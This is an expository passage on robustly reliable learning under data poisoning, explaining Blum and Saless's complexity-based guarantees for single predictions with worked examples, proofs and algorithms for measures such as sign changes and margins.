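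## How does a limit on complexity restore the guarantee?

Montasser's learner limits the total number of errors, but a refused loan applicant wants to know about one decision. Blum and Saless keep the certainty of the single-case guarantee but replace the assumption that the target function belongs to a chosen class. The user instead assumes only that the function is less complex than some stated level. Any function may then be a candidate, and the learner reports how complex the target function would have to be for the predicted label to be wrong.

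Limiting complexity requires a *complexity measure*, which gives each classifier a number for how unnatural the user considers it. For classifiers on a line, Blum and Saless use the number of sign changes. The classifier that turns negative at 6.5 has complexity 1, and the one that is also negative between 2.4 and 2.6 has complexity 3. Both fit the ten training points, but the learner can now rank them by complexity.

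### A label and two complexity levels

A *regularized robustly reliable learner* receives a training set S′, a test point x and a corruption budget b. It returns a label y and two complexity levels, c_low and c_high, that meet these conditions:

> (a) Some classifier of complexity c_low makes at most b mistakes on S′ and gives x the label y.
>
> (b) No classifier of complexity below c_high makes at most b mistakes on S′ and gives x a different label.

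*The label is therefore correct if at most b training examples are false and the target function's complexity is below c_high.* Under these assumptions, the target function makes at most b mistakes on S′. If it also gave x a different label, it would be a classifier that condition (b) excludes.

That proof doesn't use condition (a), but the condition stops the learner from giving empty guarantees. Suppose the learner answered "negative" at 2.5 in the ten-point example, with b = 0. The simplest classifier that fits the data and labels 2.5 positive has one sign change, so c_high could be 1. The learner would then guarantee that "negative" is correct if the target function is constant and no example is false. This guarantee is true but empty, because no constant function fits the ten points and so those two assumptions can never both hold. With condition (a), the problem is visible because the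 simplest classifier that fits the data and labels 2.5 negative has three sign changes, so c_low is at least 3, which is above c_high.

Blum and Saless therefore treat any output with c_high ≤ c_low as an abstention. On their conference poster, they write such outputs as "I don't know!", much as Rivest and Sloan did in 1988. The trivial solution from 1988 also still works, because a learner that always returns c_high = 0 meets both conditions and abstains on everything.

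When c_high is larger than c_low, the guarantee is useful for complexities in the interval [c_low, c_high). At c_high and above, the target function could give a different label. If the learner has found the smallest possible c_low, the data also rule out every complexity below it, because no classifier that simple makes at most b mistakes. A user who expected a simpler target function must then give up either that belief or the assumed budget of b mistakes.

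The complexity measure may also depend on the data. For instance, a user might consider a classifier unnatural if its boundary passes very close to a training example. But the learner doesn't know which examples are genuine, and a false example near the boundary could make the true rule look unnatural. The definition therefore gives each classifier the lowest complexity it would have for any clean dataset that could have led to S′. This is cautious, because a rival classifier that might be natural counts as natural.

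### Finding the simplest classifier for each label

For measures that don't depend on the data, Blum and Saless give a generic algorithm with two steps:

1. Find the simplest classifier that makes at most b mistakes on S′. Its label for x is the prediction y, and its complexity is c_low.
2. Find the simplest classifier that makes at most b mistakes on S′ and gives x a different label. Its complexity is c_high.

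The learner can do the first step once, before it receives any test points, but it has to repeat the second for each one. The speed of the second step depends on the complexity measure.

With this algorithm, c_high is never smaller than c_low, because the second step searches a subset of the classifiers searched in the first. When the two are equal, equally simple classifiers support both labels, so the learner abstains.

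With b = 2, the constant classifiers make more mistakes than the budget allows, but a classifier with one sign change can fit all ten points. The learner therefore predicts "positive" for the input 2.5, with c_low = 1. A classifier with one sign change must make at least 4 mistakes to label 2.5 negative, but a classifier with two sign changes can do so with only 2 mistakes, so c_high = 2.

The table shows the output at 2.5 for each budget up to 6, and what a user can conclude from it if they believe the target function changes sign once.

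| Budget b | Fewest sign changes for "positive" | Fewest sign changes for "negative" | Output | Conclusion if the target changes sign once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1 | 3 | positive, [1, 3) | The correct label is positive, and would be even with two sign changes |
| 2 or 3 | 1 | 2 | positive, [1, 2) | The correct label is positive |
| 4 or 5 | 0 | 1 | positive, [0, 1) | None, because a target that turns negative at 2.4 is possible |
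| 6 | 0 | 0 | abstain | None |

Each conclusion also requires that at most b examples are false. In the row for 4 or 5, the learner still outputs "positive", but that prediction is guaranteed only if the target function is constant. Above 6, the learner still abstains because both constant classifiers are within the budget.

Ignoring the interval that comes with a label can be a serious mistake. At 8.5, the learner outputs "negative, [1, 3)" for budgets of 0 and 1. It abstains at budgets of 2 and 3, because a classifier with a single sign change just above 8.5 makes only 2 mistakes. At 4 and 5 it outputs "positive, [0, 1)", because the all-positive classifier is within the budget and is the simplest one available. This last label is wrong if the target turns negative at 6.5, just as it was when the class contained only constant functions.

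The label changes in a similar way in Blum and Saless's own example, where fitting the training data takes seven sign changes. For their test point, the learner outputs "positive, [7, 9)" with a budget of 0 and "positive, [5, 7)" with a budget of 1. The two levels keep falling as the budget rises. With a budget of 6 the learner abstains, and with a budget of 7 or 8 it outputs "negative, [0, 1)".

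Neither level can rise as the budget grows, since every classifier within the smaller budget is also within the larger one. A user who allows for more false examples may therefore have to make a stronger assumption about the target function. At 2.5, allowing for one false example requires assuming fewer than three sign changes, and allowing for three requires assuming fewer than two.

### What the complexity limit adds

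The numbers at 2.5 are the same ones the 2022 learner produced as its class allowed more sign changes, arranged by budget instead of by class. For any complexity measure that doesn't depend on the data, certifying a label for complexity c is the same as running the 2022 learner on the class of all classifiers with complexity at most c.

The classifier with the narrow exception around 2.5 fits the ten points as well as it did before the limit on complexity was imposed. The only reason to dismiss it is the user's assumption that the target function is simpler, so imposing the limit adds no information from the data.

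With the new learner, nobody has to choose a class before seeing the output. The 2022 learner required the designer to fix the number of sign changes in advance. Allowing three removed every certificate at a new input, and the user couldn't tell how close the learner had come to giving one. At 2.5, the new learner reports that, assuming no examples are false, "positive" can be wrong only if the target function has at least three sign changes. A user who finds three implausible can rely on the label, and other users can treat it as an abstention. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learning* describes this as distinguishing plausible, simple explanations from arbitrary, complex ones.

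With the class of all functions, the 2022 learner abstained on every input missing from the training set. The new learner can consider all functions too, but with b = 0 it abstains only between 6 and 7, where classifiers with one sign change disagree. Its guarantee is weaker outside the range of the data than inside. At 0.5, for example, it outputs "positive, [1, 2)", because a classifier needs only one extra sign change to be negative there.

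When the complexity measure depends on the test point, a classifier may count as simple for one input and complex for another. The new definition therefore also allows guarantees that could not be stated in terms of any single hypothesis class.

### Which inputs can be certified?

For a given training set, budget b and complexity level c, the certified region is the set of inputs for which c_low ≤ c < c_high. Blum and Saless prove that this region is never larger than the agreement region of all classifiers with complexity at most c that make at most b mistakes on the training set. They also prove that the generic algorithm certifies the whole agreement region.

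No learner can certify more than the agreement region. If an input x lies outside it, two classifiers with complexity at most c and at most b mistakes disagree on x, so one of them contradicts whichever label the learner outputs. By condition (b), c_high is then at most c, so x isn't certified at level c.

Suppose an input x is inside the agreement region and at least one classifier has complexity at most c and makes at most b mistakes. The simplest classifier within the budget then has complexity at most c, so c_low ≤ c. All the classifiers that define the region give x the same label as this simplest classifier. Any classifier within the budget that gives x another label therefore has complexity above c. The algorithm sets c_high to the complexity of the simplest such classifier, so c_high > c and x is certified.

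This step assumes that a simplest contradicting classifier exists. The assumption holds when complexity is the number of sign changes, because that is always a whole number. With a continuous measure, the complexities of the contradicting classifiers could approach c without reaching it, and c_high could then be no larger than c.

The same algorithm is optimal for every complexity level c because it does not depend on c. It finds two minimum complexities, and the user compares them with whatever level seems right. Serving users who expect complicated rules therefore does not reduce coverage for users who trust simple ones.

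In the ten-point example, the agreement regions are easy to work out. The table shows the inputs with a certified label.

| Budget b | Target changes sign at most once | At most twice | At most three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all except those between 6 and 7 | 1 to 6 and 7 to 10 | only the ten training points |
| 1 | up to 5, and from 8 | 2 to 5 and 8 to 9 | none |
| 2 | up to 4, and from 9 | 3 to 4 | none |
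| 3 | up to 3, and from 10 | none | none |

Each extra false example moves the edges of the region by one training point. If classifiers can change sign at most once, the region loses inputs only near the place where the labels change. If they can change sign up to twice, the region also loses inputs at the outer ends, because a classifier can make its second change there.

Blum and Saless leave the agreement region undefined if no classifier of complexity c makes at most b mistakes. For constant functions, this happens at all four budgets in the table, since even the better constant function makes 4 mistakes. The learner then returns a c_low above the user's level, so the user knows that the assumption and the budget can't both be right.

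### Why the attacker does best by adding nothing

The certified region described so far depends on the training set the learner received, but a designer wants to know before using the system which inputs will keep their guarantee whatever an attacker does. Blum and Saless answer this for an attacker who can add up to b examples but can't change or remove existing ones, and for measures that don't depend on the data.

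Let S be the clean data and c the complexity of the target function. An input keeps its guarantee under every such attack exactly when all classifiers with complexity at most c and at most b mistakes on S agree on it. These inputs form the same agreement region as before, except that it is computed from the clean data instead of the received data. If the ten points are clean and the target turns negative at 6.5, the first column of the table above therefore also shows which inputs keep their guarantee under every such attack.

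To prove that no larger region is possible, Blum and Saless consider an attacker who adds no examples. If a rival classifier has complexity at most c, makes at most b mistakes on the clean data and mislabels x, the learner cannot rule it out, even though every example is genuine. Condition (b) then requires c_high to be at most c, so x has no guarantee at the level the target function requires.

For the other direction, suppose x is in the region and the attacker adds up to b false examples. The target function makes no mistakes on the clean examples and at most b on the added ones, so it stays within the budget and c_low ≤ c. Any classifier that mislabels x either has complexity above c or makes more than b mistakes on the clean data. The attack leaves the clean examples in place, so it can't reduce the number of mistakes a classifier makes. Therefore c_high > c, and the learner labels x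 correctly.

Adding examples can't help the attacker, because the learner takes into account every sufficiently simple classifier with up to b mistakes, whether or not an attack has happened.

Suppose the attacker adds two examples falsely labeled negative, at 2.4 and 2.6, and the learner uses b = 2. Without the attack, the output at 2.5 was "positive, [1, 2)". The classifier that turns negative at 6.5 now makes 2 mistakes, which is within the budget. The classifier that is negative up to 2.7, then positive until 6.5, also makes 2, as it did before. The output is still "positive, [1, 2)", even though the two examples nearest to the test point have false labels.

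A poorly chosen attack can strengthen the guarantee. If the two added examples are positive and lie at 1.3 and 1.7, the classifier that starts negative makes 4 mistakes instead of 2 and no longer fits the budget. Labelling 2.5 negative then takes three sign changes, so the output becomes "positive, [1, 3)".

An attacker who can replace examples is much more effective. Relabelling points 3 and 4 as negative makes both complexity levels equal to 1, so this learner abstains at 2.5, as the 2022 learner did.

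The factor of 2 in Balcan and colleagues' result doesn't appear in the add-only model, because adding examples doesn't remove any that contradict a rival hypothesis. The factor would return for the complexity-based learner if the attacker could replace examples.

Fewer inputs have a guarantee under replacement, but every guarantee the learner gives is still correct. The proof of correctness requires only that the target function make at most b mistakes on the received data, which holds in either attack model. A designer who is unsure which attacker to expect can use the same learner, but should plan for the smaller region of guaranteed inputs under replacement.

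The right attack model depends on the attacker's access. Someone who posts product reviews or sends spam can usually only add training examples, while someone who can edit a bank's loan records can also replace existing ones.

### The older use of complexity: average error

The word "regularized" comes from *regularization*, the practice of penalizing complex classifiers during training, so that a learner may accept more training errors to get a simpler rule. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* describes a theoretical basis for it called *structural risk minimization*. The designer arranges classifiers in nested classes of growing VC dimension. The learner finds the classifier with the lowest training error in each class and adds a penalty that grows with the class's VC dimension. Vapnik called this total the guaranteed risk, and the learner chooses the classifier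 that minimizes it.

For a class of VC dimension v and m clean random examples, Vapnik's bound holds for every classifier in the class with probability at least 1 − δ:

population loss < training error + √[(v(ln(2m/v) + 1) + ln(1/δ)) / m].

We can rank classifiers by their number of sign changes here too, since those with at most k sign changes have VC dimension k + 1. Suppose the learner has 10,000 clean examples, of which 60% lie below 6.5 and are positive, and the rest lie above 6.5 and are negative. If we divide a 5% chance of failure equally among four classes, we get the following bounds.

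| Sign changes allowed | Lowest training error | Penalty | Guaranteed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 3.9% | 43.9% |
| at most 1 | 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| at most 2 | 0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| at most 3 | 0% | 6.5% | 6.5% |

The learner can guarantee with 95% confidence that its chosen classifier, which has one sign change, mislabels fewer than about 5% of inputs. Allowing three sign changes raises this bound by only 1.5 percentage points, but it removed every guarantee for an individual prediction at a new input. The effects differ because a classifier that is wrong only on a tiny interval around 2.5 has a very low average error but still mislabels the applicant at 2.5.

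The two methods also use simplicity for different reasons. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, argues that in structural risk minimization, a learner needs to penalize complexity so that its training error reliably indicates its population loss. This justification doesn't assume that the truth is simple. If the truth is too complex for the classes the learner prefers, the best available classifier will have a high training error, and the user will probably notice.

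Suppose the target function is also negative between 2.4999 and 2.5001, and the inputs are spread evenly from 0.5 to 10.5. There is about an 82% chance that none of the 10,000 examples falls in this interval. A classifier that ignores the interval has a population loss only 0.002 percentage points higher, so the 5% bound still holds. If no example falls there, Blum and Saless's learner outputs "positive, [1, 3)" at 2.5 with b = 0. This label is wrong, but the guarantee doesn't apply because it requires a simple target function, and this one has three sign changes.

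In return, the guarantee for a single prediction needs no assumption about how the data were generated. Structural risk minimization requires training examples and test inputs to be independent random draws from the same source, which poisoning violates. Its bound is easy to adjust for this. If an attacker replaces 1% of the examples, each classifier's training error changes by at most 1 percentage point, so a 5% bound on risk rises to 6%. But the adjusted bound still applies to a randomly drawn input, not one that an attacker has targeted.

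Vapnik also proposed a local version of the method, which measures the loss only in a neighbourhood of the test input and adjusts the neighbourhood's width. On a database of handwritten and printed digits from the US Postal Service, a neural network that minimized training error alone misclassified 5.1% of the test images. Methods based on structural risk minimization reduced the error to about 4%, and the local version reduced it to 3.3%. The local version comes closer to a guarantee for a single prediction, but its bound still applies to the average loss over the neighbourhood.

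The two kinds of guarantee also differ in when the user must choose the complexity measure. In structural risk minimization, the user must fix the sequence of classes and their shares of the failure probability before seeing the data, because the probabilistic bound applies to a ranking chosen in advance. Blum and Saless's guarantee is an implication that involves no probability, so it remains true even if the user picks the measure after seeing the training set. But a user who searches for a measure that supports a preferred label gains no reason to believe that the target function is simple by that measure.

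## Which complexity measures can be computed, and at what cost?

The complexity measure also determines how much computation the learner needs. For an arbitrary measure, the generic algorithm needs a new training run for every test point, as the 2022 learner did. Blum and Saless found several measures for which the learner can do most of the computation in advance or needs no training.

The measures differ in what the learner must know before it can say how complex a classifier is.

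| Measure | A classifier is complex if | Depends on the classifier and |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sign changes | its label changes often along a line | nothing else |
| Polynomial degree | its boundary needs a polynomial of high degree | nothing else |
| Local margin | its boundary is close to the test point | the test point |
| Interval probability mass | some of its intervals contain few training examples | the training data |
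| Global margin | its boundary is close to the test point or to any training example | both |

With either kind of margin, no single classifier is the simplest for all inputs, so the learner computes only the two complexity levels for the given test point instead of constructing a whole classifier.

### Sign changes on a line

For sign changes, the learner uses dynamic programming, a method that solves a problem by solving smaller versions of it and storing the answers. It sorts the training points from left to right. Let P(i, j) be the fewest sign changes in a classifier that is positive at point i and makes at most j mistakes on the first i points, and let N(i, j) be the same number for a classifier that is negative at point i. If point i has a positive label, then

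P(i, j) = min{ P(i − 1, j), N(i − 1, j) + 1 }.

The classifier was either already positive at the previous point or has just changed sign. If point i has a negative label, classifying it as positive counts as one mistake, so j − 1 replaces j on the right-hand side. The rule for N is the same with the signs swapped. The learner fills in these tables from left to right, then a second pair from right to left.

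When a test point arrives, the learner reads the entries for its two neighbours. In the ten-point example, the neighbours of 2.5 are points 2 and 3. The table shows the fewest sign changes on each side.

| Mistakes allowed on that side | Left side, positive at 2 | Left side, negative at 2 | Right side, positive at 3 | Right side, negative at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | impossible | 1 | impossible |
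| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The learner tries every way of dividing the budget between the two sides, with all four combinations of labels for the test point's neighbours. To join the two sides through the test point, it then adds one sign change for each neighbour whose label differs from the one it is testing.

With a budget of 2, labelling 2.5 negative takes the fewest sign changes when both mistakes are on the left. The left side is then all negative and needs no sign changes, the right side needs one, and joining them adds another, for a total of 2. Labelling 2.5 positive takes only the one change on the right. The output is therefore "positive, [1, 2)", as before, but the learner finds it without retraining.

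For m training examples, each table has about m(b + 1) entries, and each entry takes a fixed number of steps to compute. After the learner locates the test point among the sorted examples, it computes the answer in O(b) steps. With 10,000 examples and a budget of b = 10, each table has 110,000 entries, but a test point requires only 44 combinations. Blum and Saless note that the method also extends to more than two classes.

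Repeating the calculation for every budget up to some maximum B takes on the order of B² steps. A faster way of combining the tables takes about (B + C)^1.5 steps, where C is the largest number of sign changes in them. If B is 10,000 and C is much smaller, the faster method takes about a million steps instead of 100 million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

### How many examples are enough?

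Blum and Saless also worked out how much data this measure needs. Suppose the target function has c sign changes and the clean examples are a random sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, a user who assumes at most c sign changes gets a guarantee on at least a share 1 − ε of inputs, whatever b examples an attacker adds, if

m ≥ (2c/ε) · (2(b + 1) + 8 ln(2c/δ)).

The one condition is that at least a share ε/(2c) of the inputs must lie on each side of every sign change, before the next sign change.

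To prove this, we mark an interval containing a fraction ε/(2c) of the inputs on each side of every sign change in the target. These 2c intervals together contain at most a fraction ε of the inputs. Suppose each interval contains at least b + 1 training examples. A classifier that makes at most b mistakes must then label at least one example in every interval correctly, so it must change sign within the marked intervals around each of the target's changes. If it can change sign only c times, all its changes are inside these intervals, and it agrees with the target everywhere else.

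The rest of the proof calculates how large a sample puts b + 1 examples in every interval. For c = 3, b = 10, ε = 10% and δ = 5%, the formula gives

m ≥ 60 × (22 + 38.3) ≈ 3,618.

Each interval contains one-sixtieth of the inputs, so a sample of this size puts about 60 examples in each, although 11 are enough. The formula overestimates the number of examples needed because it sums two requirements when the proof needs only the larger one. Using the larger one alone gives about 2,300 examples, and exact binomial probabilities reduce this to roughly 1,200.

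Each additional false example the user wants to allow for adds 120 examples to the bound. If the attacker can replace examples instead of adding them, a rival classifier may make up to 2b mistakes on the clean data. Substituting 2b for b in the bound gives about 4,818 examples.

With the values above, the theorem requires every stretch between two sign changes to contain at least 1.67% of the inputs, which a target function with a narrow exception may not satisfy. If one stretch contains only 0.1%, the user has to lower ε to 0.6% to apply the theorem. This raises the bound to about 60,300 examples, but the guarantee then covers 99.4% of inputs.

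### Local margin and nearest-neighbour voting

Most data have more than one feature, so counting sign changes along a line isn't possible. The *local margin* of a classifier at x is the distance r from x to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. The complexity is 1/r, so a classifier is simple at x if its boundary is far from x. This definition requires only a distance between inputs.

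The learner can find the simplest classifier for each label directly. *With a budget of b mistakes, the simplest classifier that gives x the label y has complexity 1/r, where r is the distance from x to the (b + 1)st nearest training example with a label other than y.*

The margin can't be larger than r. A classifier that makes at most b mistakes must correctly label at least one of the b + 1 nearest examples with a label other than y, so it labels a point within distance r of x differently from x. A margin of exactly r is possible, because a classifier can give the label y to everything closer than r to x and follow the training labels elsewhere. At most b examples with another label are that close, so this classifier makes at most b mistakes.

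With a budget of 2 in the ten-point example, the learner finds the third nearest example with each label. For the test point 2.5, the third nearest negative example is point 9, at a distance of 6.5. The third nearest positive example is 1.5 away, with points 1 and 4 tied at that distance. Labelling 2.5 positive therefore has complexity 1/6.5, or 0.15, and labelling it negative has complexity 1/1.5, or 0.67. The learner outputs "positive, [0.15, 0.67)". This means the label is correct if at most two examples are false and the true label doesn't change within 1.5 of the test point.

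This calculation is closely related to nearest-neighbour voting, in which a learner gives x the most common label among its k nearest training examples. With two classes and no ties in distance, the label predicted from the local margin is the majority vote of the 2b + 1 nearest neighbours. This is because the learner moves outward from x and picks the first label to appear on b + 1 examples, which must be the majority label among the first 2b + 1.

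The predicted label can therefore change with the budget. In Blum and Saless's example, seven positive examples lie near the test point, and a larger group of negative ones lies farther out. The learner predicts "positive" for budgets from 1 to 6 but "negative" from 7 to 16, because with a budget of 7, all seven nearby positive examples could be false.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, gave a stability certificate for such votes. Suppose the winning label has s₁ votes and the runner-up has s₂. Each poisoned example can move at most one vote from the winner to the runner-up, so the prediction stays the same if the attacker poisons at most

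⌈(s₁ − s₂)/2⌉ − 1

examples, where the brackets mean rounding up. (The way the learner breaks ties can raise this number by one.)

To compare the two certificates, suppose a user believes that the true label is constant within some distance of x, and that this region contains nine positive examples and two negative ones. A vote among these eleven examples is stable against three poisoned examples, but a fourth could leave five positive and six negative. The local margin certifies that the positive label is correct for any budget from 2 to 8, because a negative label would require all nine positive examples to be false. A budget below 2 is inconsistent with the user's belief, which requires at least two examples in the region to be false.

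The larger number depends entirely on the belief that the label is constant in the region, which the stability certificate doesn't need.

Local margin works for any number of classes and requires no training. For each test point, the learner measures the distance to every training example and finds the (b + 1)st smallest distance for each label. With a million examples and 100 features, this takes on the order of 100 million steps per test point.

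Voting of this kind can perform well on real images. Jia and colleagues measured certified accuracy, a lower bound on accuracy under any attack of a given size, on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With 1,000 poisoned training examples, voting among all neighbours within a fixed radius had a certified accuracy 40.8% higher than Deep Partition Aggregation. One reason is that changing an example can affect two of the voting models in Deep Partition Aggregation, but only one vote among neighbours.

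### Global margin and the conflict graph

Unlike the local margin, the *global margin* also accounts for how close the boundary comes to training examples. It is the smallest distance from the test point or any genuine training example to a point that the classifier labels differently, and the complexity is again 1 divided by this distance. Because it is unknown which examples are genuine, the learner may leave out up to b training examples when maximizing the margin.

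If a classifier has a margin of r, two examples with different labels must be at least 2r apart, because the boundary between them is at least r from each. Conversely, if all such pairs are at least 2r apart, the classifier that copies the label of the nearest example has a margin of at least r. If it didn't, some point z less than r from an example x would get a different label from x. That label would come from another example y at least as close to z as x is, so x and y would be less than 2r apart, which contradicts the assumption.

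For a given r, the learner can therefore draw a *conflict graph*, linking any two training examples that have different labels and are less than 2r apart. If the true rule has a margin of r, at least one example in every linked pair must be false. The smallest number of false examples that can explain the data is thus the size of the minimum vertex cover, the smallest set that includes at least one example from every linked pair.

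Finding a minimum vertex cover is hard for graphs in general, a fact that Gupta and colleagues' proof relies on. With two classes, however, the problem is easy because every link joins a positive example to a negative one, which makes the graph *bipartite*.

The solution uses a *matching*, a set of links that share no ends. A cover must include a different member for each link in a matching, so it is at least as large as any matching. By Kőnig's theorem, the minimum cover in a bipartite graph is exactly as large as the largest matching. Fast algorithms can find such a matching.

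Suppose a user assumes a margin of 1.25 in the ten-point example. Examples with different labels then conflict if they are less than 2.5 apart, so the conflicting pairs are 5–7, 6–7 and 6–8. The largest matching consists of 5–7 and 6–8, so at least two examples must be false. Dropping 6 and 7 removes every conflict.

To test a label for x, the learner must also drop every example that has a different label and lies within the conflict distance of x. It then finds the smallest cover for the remaining links. If 2.5 is negative, the labels of points 1 to 4 must all be false, and covering the three original links still requires dropping two more examples, for a total of six. The table gives the totals for three test points.

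| Test point | False examples needed for "positive" | False examples needed for "negative" | Guarantee at a margin of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 6 | positive, for budgets 2 to 5 |
| 5.5 | 2 | 3 | positive, for budget 2 |
| 6.5 | 2 | 2 | none |

In practice, the user supplies the budget, and the learner has to find the largest possible margin for each label. This margin depends only on the distances between examples, so the learner has a limited number of values to try.

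### Updating a matching instead of starting again

Blum and Saless compute the matchings for the training data in advance. The learner sorts the distances between examples with different labels and adds the links from shortest to longest. After each new link, it looks for an *augmenting path*, a chain that starts and ends at unmatched examples and whose links are alternately outside and inside the matching. Swapping the links along this path adds one link to the matching. The learner stops when the matching has more than b links, because any larger margin would require too many false examples.

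When a test point arrives, the learner gives it a tentative label. For each training example that conflicts with that label, it adds a copy of the test point linked only to that example. Some minimum cover therefore includes the conflicting examples instead of their copies. The learner then enlarges the stored matching with at most one augmenting path per copy. For a negative label at 2.5, the four copies can pair immediately with points 1 to 4, which the stored matching (5–7 and 6–8) leaves unmatched. This gives a matching of size six, as in the table.

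The learner repeats this in a binary search over the margins. It can immediately reject any margin at which more than b examples conflict with the tentative label.

The computation is manageable when the budget is small. With 10,000 examples divided equally between two classes, the learner must first compute 25 million distances. But as long as ten examples are enough to cover every link, the graph has at most 50,000 links, because each example has only 5,000 possible partners. A binary search over 50,000 margins takes about 16 rounds. Each round needs at most ten searches for an augmenting path, so testing a label takes at most about 8 million steps. A budget of 1,000 would allow far more links and searches. For dense graphs, Blum and Saless suggest repairing the matching after removing the conflicting examples, or using other dynamic matching algorithms.

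Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer (2013) had already used the connection between margins and vertex covers in *Efficient Classification for Metric Data*, where structural risk minimization balances a large margin against the number of training errors. They described classifiers by how quickly their scores can change with distance, which is roughly the inverse of the margin. *Nearly optimal classification for semimetrics* (2015) gives running times for finding the margin with the best error bound. With n examples, the exact method takes on the order of n^4.373 steps, while finding a bound within a factor of 2 of the best takes about n² log n. For 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, the exact method takes more than 100 million times as many steps. Blum and Saless use the same graph to find the two complexity levels for an individual test point.

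*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) showed that the basic matching calculation is practical on real data. The researchers removed the fewest training examples needed to separate two classes by a chosen distance, then trained ordinary classifiers on the rest to make them resist small changes to test inputs. On nine datasets, this multiplied the average change needed to fool a nearest-neighbour classifier by between 1.2 and 4.7. They didn't calculate any guarantees against poisoning.

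### Why a third class makes the problem hard

With three or more classes, the conflict graph need not be bipartite. Three examples with three different labels can all conflict with each other. The largest matching then has one link, but removing all the conflicts requires dropping two examples, so the equality in Kőnig's theorem does not hold.

Blum and Saless prove that finding the exact complexity levels for global margin is NP-hard in this case. Their proof starts with a network in which every node has exactly three links. Minimum vertex cover is already hard for such networks. Unless four nodes are all linked to each other, we can quickly colour the nodes with three colours so that linked nodes have different colours. The colours become the labels of the training examples.

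The examples must also be placed so that the right pairs conflict. Each link in the network becomes a feature, and each node becomes an example with a 1 for each of its three links and zeros elsewhere. The examples for two linked nodes have one 1 in common and differ in four places, while those for two unlinked nodes have none in common and differ in six. If examples with different labels conflict when they differ in fewer than five places, the conflict graph is the original network. A fast way to calculate the fewest false examples would therefore also solve the vertex cover problem.

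An approximation can still give a valid guarantee if it never overestimates the number of false examples that a rival label needs. The size of a matching never overestimates this number, since each link in the matching requires a separate false example. *Maximum Margin Multiclass Nearest Neighbors* (Kontorovich and Weiss, 2014) uses a method that finds a cover at most twice the minimum size in O(n²) steps. Such a cover can be found by adding links to a matching until no more fit, then taking both ends of every link. The matching is then at least half as large as the minimum cover, so a learner that relied on it could certify about half the best possible budget or more.

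### Other measures, and what remains untested

*Interval probability mass* applies to data on a line and penalizes intervals that contain few training examples. A classifier's complexity is the sum of m/(1 + mᵢ) over the intervals into which it divides the line, where m is the total number of training examples and mᵢ is the number in the ith interval. The rule that turns negative at 6.5 has complexity 10/7 + 10/5, or about 3.4. If it also makes an exception for point 3, the complexity rises to about 12.8.

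Dynamic programming works for this measure too, but the tables must also record where the current interval began. With 10,000 examples and a budget of 10, a table has about 1.1 billion entries instead of 110,000. The proof also assumes an attacker who changes labels but doesn't add or move examples.

*Polynomial degree* applies to classifiers that output the sign of a polynomial, so a straight boundary has degree 1. With one feature, the learner can use the method for sign changes, because a polynomial of degree d can change sign at any d chosen places. With more features, Blum and Saless assume access to a routine that finds the lowest-degree polynomial within the mistake budget. The learner must rerun it for every test point, after adding b + 1 copies of the point with the opposite label. Even deciding whether degree 1 is enough requires fitting a linear classifier with few mistakes, which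 is hard when there are many features.

The learner can therefore avoid retraining for sign changes, interval probability mass, local margin and, with two classes, global margin. It has to retrain for polynomial degree in several dimensions, and for exact answers about global margin with three or more classes. The benefit of not retraining is clearest for sign changes, where only the time to find the test point's position grows with the dataset. With either margin, the learner has to compare each test point with the training examples.

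These results concern the number of steps, not measured running times. Blum and Saless's preprint proves them and illustrates them with small constructed examples, but contains no tests on real datasets. The abstract of the 2026 version also mentions no experiments.

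## Can the assumption about complexity be trusted?

The complexity-based guarantee depends on the user's belief that the target function is simple. Training data can provide evidence against that belief but cannot confirm it. If the learner returns c_low = 7 with a budget of 0, either the target has at least seven sign changes or some examples are false. But no dataset can set an upper limit on the number of sign changes, because a function can always change sign more often between the training points and still fit them all.

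Learning theory doesn't provide an upper limit either. Sterkenburg's justification for preferring simple rules avoids claiming that the truth is simple, but the certificate needs that claim. Sterkenburg also discusses the difficulty that any such justification is relative to a model, a set of hypotheses that someone has already chosen. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects that the word "simplicity" is vague. A complexity measure removes the vagueness, but the user has to choose the measure, and two reasonable choices can favour opposite labels.

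### Simple in which units?

The bank's four-line file contains refusals at 20,000 and 30,000 and approvals at 45,000 and 60,000. Suppose an applicant earns 37,000 and the bank uses the local margin with a budget of 0, so the nearest example determines the label. If the bank measures distance by subtracting incomes, the nearest example is the refusal at 30,000. The learner outputs "refuse", which is correct if the decision doesn't change within 7,000 of the applicant's income.

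The bank could just as reasonably compare incomes by their ratio, which is the same as comparing them on a logarithmic scale. The approval at 45,000 is then nearest, because 45/37 is about 1.22 and 37/30 is about 1.23. The learner outputs "approve", which is correct if the decision doesn't change within a factor of 1.22 of the applicant's income. Both guarantees are true, but neither applies, because the bank's real cutoff of 40,000 is too close to that income.

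Taking logarithms does not affect the number of sign changes, which depends only on the order of the inputs. But the order can also be a convention. A rule that flags card payments between 10 pm and 6 am has two sign changes if the day starts at midnight, but one if it starts at 6 am.

A more contrived recoding can reverse a label. In the ten-point example, suppose we swap the interval from 2.4 to 2.6 with the interval from 8.4 to 8.6 and leave all other numbers unchanged. No training point moves, so the learner receives the same data. But the test point 2.5 now has the code 8.5, where the learner outputs "negative, [1, 3)" instead of "positive, [1, 3)". The rule that turns negative at 6.5 had one sign change in the old code and has five in the new one. The ten examples give no reason to prefer either code, so the user has to know what the numbers stand for.

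Blum and Saless leave this judgement to the user, so their learner reports c_low and c_high instead of only a label. A user who is unsure about the measure can try two. If both give the same label, it is correct as long as the target is simple enough by at least one of them and the poisoning stays within the budget. If they give different labels, at most one of the two simplicity assumptions can be true. The bank could refuse an applicant with 25,000 under either measure of distance, and have a person decide about the applicant with 37,000.

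The user has to assume something, because the learner can't certify its prediction for any new input if every function is a candidate. A fixed hypothesis class, such as the income cutoffs, is also an assumption that data can't confirm.

### A label that reverses as the budget grows

Blum and Saless give an example in which the label changes from positive to negative as the budget grows. The example has 16 training points on a line, seven positive and nine negative. The test point lies in the middle of a run of four positive points.

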